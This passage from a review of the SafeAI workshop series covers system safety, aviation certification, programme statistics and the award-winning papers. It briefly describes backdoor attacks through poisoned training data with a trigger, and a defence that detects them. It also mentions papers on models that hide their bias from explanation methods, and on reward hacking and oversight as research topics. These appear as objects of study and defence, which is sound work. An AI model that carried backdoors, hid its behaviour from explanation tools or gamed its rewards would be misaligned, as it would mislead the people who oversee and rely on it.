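Comparisons between scores can also mislead. Two people who are completely opposed on a subject that matters fully to both get a score of 1, but a thousand people split evenly into two hostile camps get only about 0.5, because half of all random pairs come from the same camp. Averaging over subjects can hide a high score on one of them. Kierans and colleagues' second case involves a self-driving car and a pedestrian across eight kinds of traffic event. With the researchers' importance values and complete conflict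 on all eight, one car and one pedestrian score about 0.70 on collisions with pedestrians but only 0.21 overall, which is less than the score for the shop. Anyone using the measure for safety should therefore look at the scores for individual subjects and be wary of the total.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

Roel Dobbe's invited talk drew on system safety, a branch of engineering that studies accidents in complex machinery and the organisations that run it. The talk followed his 2022 handbook chapter, *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, which applies seven lessons from the engineer Nancy Leveson to AI.

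| Leveson's lesson | Dobbe's application to AI |
|---|---|
| Reliable parts do not guarantee a safe system | Correcting bias in a crime-prediction model does not stop police from over-policing some neighbourhoods |
| Chains of events explain accidents poorly | After a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, investigators also criticised a design that let drivers stop paying attention for long periods |
| Probabilities may not be the best way to understand risk | Dutch authorities used risk scores to look for fraud without safeguards against false accusations |
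| Operators' errors come from their working environment | When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the driver was looking at a phone, but investigators also faulted Uber's oversight |
| Reliable software can still be unsafe | Large language models are so flexible that developers struggle to set safety requirements for them |
| Systems drift towards higher risk | Audits, accident investigations and reporting systems can detect the drift |
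| Blame is the enemy of safety | Staff must be able to report problems without fear |

Dobbe mainly argued that no choice of model or algorithm can by itself make an AI system safe, because safety also depends on the people and institutions around it. Whoever controls a process needs a goal that includes safety limits, a way to act, a way to observe the results and an adequate model of the process. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Dobbe argued that the system used illegitimate data, lacked safeguards and took no account of what an accusation does to a family. If the designers had included those effects in their model, they would have seen the need for a proper way to contest the result.

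On this view, a latent shield is at most one layer of protection, because it relies on estimated probabilities and a model of the agent's immediate surroundings.

One objection is that the "whole system" has no clear boundary. Dobbe, following Leveson, includes the conditions that designers can partly control and assigns responsibility for the rest to other institutions. This is workable, but the evidence for system safety is less convincing. Dobbe's cases are accidents examined afterwards, and they show that technical explanations were incomplete, not that system safety would have prevented the harm. One case even counts against it, because Boeing bypassed checks on the 737 MAX despite aviation's reputation for safety culture, and two of the planes crashed. Dobbe blamed Boeing's own culture and also warned that the flexibility of AI makes system safety methods hard to apply.

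Dobbe's approach also conflicts with Ashton's, which traces causes in order to assign blame. Dobbe was one of the two discussants for Ashton's paper on side effects. Dobbe writes in the chapter that an organisation can hold people accountable without a culture of blame if it has fair procedures for judging mistakes. This suits an investigator who wants to prevent further accidents, but a court still has to decide who pays for the damage.

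Dobbe has continued to make the argument, most directly in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a reply to the International AI Safety Report. Bonnie Johnson's talk applied system safety to AI that advises military staff on whether to fire a weapon. According to the abstract on SafeAI's *Speakers* page, the talk covered five studies, including work on trust between people and machines and on the risks of using such advice in air and missile defence.

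### Certifying machine learning for aircraft

Developers need a regulator's approval before machine learning can go into service in aviation. Ganesh Pai's keynote described two ways to provide the confidence that approval requires.

The traditional approach to certification is development assurance, in which developers follow a prescribed process strict enough to keep serious errors out. For aircraft software, the process comes from DO-178, a standard that dates from the 1980s. This approach suits machine learning poorly, because a network's behaviour comes largely from its training data, and engineers cannot trace each part of that behaviour back to a written requirement.

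The newer approach is an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Developers have more freedom in their methods but must show how the evidence supports each claim. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) cites the computer scientist John Rushby's view that this approach has helped reduce accidents and deaths in several industries. It has also worked where rules do not yet exist, and *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) gives the example of drones that fly beyond their operator's sight.

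Pai proposed combining the two in a dynamic assurance case, which continues to incorporate evidence after the system enters service. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes how evidence from development supports one part of the argument, while software calculates the level of confidence that a required property still holds as the aircraft operates. The 2023 paper applies the idea to an unmanned aircraft that steers itself on the ground and uses a neural network as one of its sensors. If confidence in the network's reading fell too far, the aircraft could slow down or stop.

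This moves some of the difficulty to the confidence calculation, which could also be wrong in unfamiliar conditions. The 2020 paper acknowledges this and leaves assurance of its own measures to future work. Regulators also have to accept the method. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) found that carmakers already used assurance cases heavily, but that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) did not explicitly mention them in its guidance on machine learning.

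Aviation rules on AI have advanced since the keynote but remain unfinished. EASA published its first formal proposal on trustworthy AI in November 2025. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to adapt the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA took comments on a new version of its AI guidance until 12 August 2026. In September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency as still moving towards requirements for specific areas.

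The main industry standard, ED-324, is late. Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, set up a joint committee for it in 2019, and Pai served in SAE's part of the committee. In August 2025, they hoped to publish the standard in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Until it is published, manufacturers can prepare with detailed drafts.

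The workshop's two special sessions, on Confiance.ai and EnnCore, were both part of the effort to justify trust in machine learning. Confiance.ai was developing a software platform for trustworthy AI engineering. One of its talks, *Justifying trust in AI/ML system using Engineering Models and Assurance Cases* (Adeljouma, Chenevier and colleagues, 2022), combined assurance cases with engineers' models of the system. EnnCore sought guarantees of the safety, transparency and robustness of the neural networks themselves. Its paper in the proceedings had eleven authors, including the workshop's co-chair Xiaowei Huang.

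### What argument can settle

Some of these claims need no experiment. The example of the robot with the vase is enough to show that the usual definition of a side effect is too loose. Logic alone shows that people's behaviour is poor evidence of what they want if the system observing them has shaped that behaviour. Dobbe needed only a few real accidents to show that a technically sound component can do harm in a badly run organisation.

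Only measurements can show how much recommenders change people's tastes and whether dynamic assurance cases catch failures that ordinary certification misses. An assurance case at least makes missing measurements easy to find, because every claim in it must be linked to evidence.

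## How the 2022 programme compares with other editions

SafeAI ran five times between 2019 and 2023, so the 2022 programme, which mixed experiments, legal argument and certification, can be compared with four others. The organisers published the main figures each year. The figures for the first three editions are in *Reports of the Workshops Held at the 2019 AAAI Conference* (Barash, Castillo-Effen and colleagues, 2019), *The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence 2020 Workshop Program* (Bang, Barash and colleagues, 2020) and *The AAAI-21 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI 2021)* (Espinoza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2021). Those for the last two are in the accounts by Aha and colleagues and Pedroza and colleagues.

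| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Honolulu | New York | Online | Online | Washington, DC |
| Submissions | 33 | 45 | 44 | 53 | 48 |
| Full papers | 12 | 13 | 13 | 18 | 17 |
| Posters or short papers | 10 | 15 | 11 | 12 | 11 |
| Full-paper acceptance rate | 36% | 29% | 29.5% | 34.0% | 35% |
| Overall acceptance rate | 67% | 67% | 56.8% | 62.3% | 58% |
| Organisers | 5 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 8 |

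The percentages for 2019 are calculated from the counts. Barash and colleagues gave an acceptance rate of 39%, which matches neither the 12 full papers (36%) nor all 22 accepted papers (67%). They may have added to the 12 full papers one by the invited speaker Peter Eckersley, which dblp's *SafeAI@AAAI 2019* lists in the proceedings, since 13 out of 33 is 39%.

The 2022 edition drew the most submissions, 61% more than the first. Over the same period the number of workshops at AAAI grew from 16 to 39, so some of SafeAI's growth may reflect a bigger conference.

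Based on the papers listed in the programme, the acceptance rate was similar in all three years, at 31% in 2020, 29.5% in 2021 and 30% in 2022. The 2022 rate looks higher than the previous two in the organisers' figures, probably because of how they counted. They reported 18 full papers in 2022, when the programme had 16, and 13 in 2020, when it had 14.

The next table shows how the organisers grouped the papers and which won the Best Paper Award. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system about as versatile as a person. Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on learning systems and defences against them.

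| Edition | Session themes | Best paper |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Safe planning and operation; new paradigms and AGI safety; automated driving; requirements and characteristics; adversarial machine learning | Detecting backdoors in neural networks |
| 2020 | Adversarial machine learning; assurance cases; the AI safety landscape; fairness and bias; uncertainty | Two winners: comparing estimates of uncertainty; safe driving with uncertain perception |
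| 2021 | Dynamic safety and anomalies; assurance; adversarial machine learning and trustworthiness; safe autonomous agents | Predicting crashes in a driving simulator |
| 2022 | Bias, fairness and value alignment; interpretability and accountability; robustness and uncertainty; safe reinforcement learning; testing and assessment | Latent shielding |
| 2023 | Learning and explainability; assurance cases and datasets; failure analysis and verification; attacks; deep reinforcement learning; four sessions of short presentations | Assessing tools that verify robustness |

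### Topics from year to year

Session titles are a rough guide to a programme's topics, because the organisers have to fit the accepted papers into four or five groups. The count below therefore goes by individual paper. It covers the 72 full papers in the thematic sessions and leaves out posters, special sessions and the short presentations of 2023. A paper counts towards a topic if its title shows that the topic is a main subject, and it can count towards two. The titles for 2020 and 2022 come from SafeAI's programmes, which include papers missing from the proceedings, and those for the other years come from dblp. Another reader would probably classify one or two papers differently.

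| Topic | 2019 (12 papers) | 2020 (14) | 2021 (13) | 2022 (16) | 2023 (17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks and defences | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Fairness and bias | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Human values, side effects and control | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Assurance, testing and verification | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Each of the first three editions had a session on attacks, but the 2022 edition did not. The number of papers on attacks had already fallen in 2021. That year's session on adversarial machine learning and trustworthiness had three papers, and only one, on face recognition, was about resisting attacks. Another was about generative adversarial networks, where "adversarial" means that two networks train against each other, and the third was about detecting deepfakes. The 2020 count would rise from two to four if it included two papers on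 models that hide their bias from the methods meant to explain them.

The number of papers on attacks may have been low in 2022 because authors submitted them to another AAAI workshop that year, Adversarial Machine Learning and Beyond, which was not on the workshop lists for 2019 or 2020. The number rose again at SafeAI 2023, which had six full papers and three short presentations on attacks, several of them on poisoned training data. This increase could also be due to chance. If the seven full papers on attacks in 2022 and 2023 were divided at random between the two programmes, a split at least this uneven would occur about 9% of the time.

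The rise of reinforcement learning is harder to attribute to chance. If the ten titles had been distributed at random among the 72 papers, the probability that none would fall in the first two editions is less than 1%. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the dividing line was chosen after looking at the numbers. Posters on the subject had also appeared in both 2019 and 2020, including one in 2019 on addictive behaviour in trained agents. Work on making such agents safer peaked in 2022, since two of the four titles in 2023 are about attacks, one on policies designed to defeat other agents and the other on using reinforcement learning to find a system's weaknesses.

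Fairness appears in the programme only in even years, the kind of pattern that small numbers can produce by chance. Nothing in the organisers' reports suggests that anyone planned it.

The row on values and side effects is even less robust. Hal Ashton wrote one of the two 2022 papers and co-wrote the other, so the row would have been empty that year without Ashton. The three papers in 2019 came from three separate groups. Hoang proposed a route to aligning AI systems, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein studied the side effects of planning with simplified models, and Riedl and Harrison studied agents that people can safely interrupt.

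Assurance grew more steadily than any other topic, from one paper to five, partly because some researchers kept returning. Banks and Ashmore presented in 2019 and 2021, and Picardi, Hawkins, Paterson and Habli had papers in both 2020 and 2023. Ganesh Pai, who gave the 2022 keynote on aviation, had co-written a 2020 paper on how machine-learning components contribute to hazards.

These counts don't show why a topic rose or fell, because the organisers never published a breakdown of submissions by subject. A drop from three fairness papers one year to none the next could mean that authors submitted fewer or that reviewers rated them lower.

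### Best papers

The first award went to Bryant Chen and colleagues at IBM Research, according to *SafeAI Workshop* (2019) by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which co-organised that edition. They had found a way to detect backdoor attacks, in which somebody plants doctored examples in the training data so that the network misbehaves whenever an input contains a certain trigger. Their method looks for these examples by sorting the network's internal responses into clusters.

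In 2020 SafeAI gave the award to two papers. Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues used safety-related measures to compare methods by which a network estimates its own uncertainty. Salay and colleagues asked how a car should apply formal rules of safe driving when its interpretation of sensor data is uncertain. The 2021 winners, Nair and colleagues, evaluated networks that predict crashes. Three of the four had presented the idea at the first SafeAI in 2019. In 2023 the award went to König, Bosman, Hoos and van Rijn for a paper SafeAI lists as *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in CPU-based Local Robustness Verification*. The tools they assessed check whether small changes to an input can change a network's output.

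Three of the six winning papers evaluated existing methods, and two were about driving. The latent shielding paper by He et al. is the only winner about an agent trained by reinforcement learning. No legal, philosophical or policy paper has won, though Ashton presented papers on law in both 2021 and 2022.

Participants chose the winners in 2020 and 2021, and the chairs chose them in 2022 and 2023. SafeAI gave no reason for the change. The move online can't have been the reason, because participants had already voted at the online workshop in 2021. The change may not have mattered much, since the programme committee drew up the shortlist under both systems. Two years of each system are too few to tell whether the chairs' preferences differed from the participants'.

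### The call and the accepted papers

SafeAI's call for 2022 listed 18 topics, including reward hacking, corrigibility and scalable oversight (supervising AI whose work people cannot easily check). These three have since become familiar from work on more capable systems, but none appears in the titles of the 28 papers and posters on the programme. The closest match is a poster by Rajendran and colleagues on a learning agent that has a human step in when it predicts something abnormal. It involves human oversight, but not scalable oversight, because a person can recognise the agent's mistakes. AGI and safety education were also on the list, and no title mentions them either.

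Other topics in the call were better represented. Two papers dealt with uncertainty, one covered both side effects and liability, and testing had its own session. A small team can produce a result on these subjects in six to eight pages with a modest network or a diagram. Corrigibility and scalable oversight were harder to study at that scale in 2021, when the papers were written, because they matter most for systems more capable than those most academics could train.

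The organisers used the same eight guiding questions, with small changes of wording, in their 2021, 2022 and 2023 documents, so the call describes the scope of the whole series and doesn't predict the 2022 programme. Other editions covered some topics that 2022 lacked. The first had a session on AGI safety and a paper by Riedl and Harrison on interruption. In 2020 Kovařík and Carey had a poster on AI debate, a proposed form of scalable oversight in which two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. In 2023 Peter Barnett, Stuart Russell and two colleagues presented a paper on learning a reward function from several teachers, and Russell joined Song-Chun Zhu and Mark Nitzberg for a panel on AGI and alignment.

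Language models are a more striking gap, because no title in any of the five editions names one, posters included. In 2022, Dobbe's chapter and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's paper did touch on the subject. The 2023 edition just missed the surge of interest. Its deadline for full manuscripts was 11 November 2022, according to SafeAI's *The AAAI's Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, nineteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By 2024 the organisers of a related workshop, AISafety, were naming generative AI and large language models at the top of their call and warning of "harmful or untruthful responses".

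### Related workshops and the end of the series

AISafety is SafeAI's sister workshop, held with the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). In 2022 it met in Vienna on 24 and 25 July, and all eight editors of the *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2022 (AISafety 2022)* (Pedroza, Chen and colleagues, 2022) had co-chaired SafeAI five months earlier. The same circle of researchers therefore had two outlets that year, and a topic missing from one may have appeared at the other. The following summer AISafety merged for one edition with a workshop on safe reinforcement learning, as the title of *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Safe Reinforcement Learning 2023* (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2023) shows. Safe reinforcement learning had been the subject of SafeAI 2022's fourth session, and by 2023 it had enough of a following to support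 its own workshop.

Another group of organisers gave existential risk more prominence at a 2022 workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In their announcement, *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*, they wrote that it was, to their knowledge, the first workshop at a top machine-learning conference to emphasise and openly discuss existential risks. SafeAI had included a poster on existential risk, but this hardly disproves their claim, since SafeAI's call never used the term and AAAI covers AI more broadly.

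Robustness and monitoring were central to both SafeAI and the NeurIPS workshop, and an author with a paper on detecting unfamiliar inputs could have sent it to either. The NeurIPS workshop offered $50,000 for the best papers and another $50,000 for researchers who explained how their work related to existential risk and engaged with existing arguments on the subject, while SafeAI gave its winners a certificate. A prize of that size gives authors a reason to write about catastrophe whether or not it shaped their research, so the papers would need careful reading. But it also makes them explain a connection that SafeAI's authors could leave unstated.

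SafeAI probably ended with the 2023 edition, the last for which its home page gives dates. Many workshop chairs co-wrote the report on AAAI's 2024 workshops (Akinli-Kocak, Bianco and colleagues), but none of SafeAI's did. That alone is weak evidence, because several workshops in 2022 filed no report. Eight of the nine SafeAI 2022 co-chairs later edited the *Proceedings of the IJCAI 2024 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety 2024)* (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2024), from a meeting in Jeju, South Korea, that August.

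AAAI also continued to hold events on AI safety. Its main conference in 2024 had a special track on safe, robust and responsible AI, whose papers fill *38th AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence 2024. Proceedings. No.19* (Wooldridge, 2024). On 3 March 2025 AAAI hosted a workshop on datasets and evaluators for AI safety. MLCommons, an industry body that develops benchmarks, reported that its president, Peter Mattson, spoke there about standard tests for safety.
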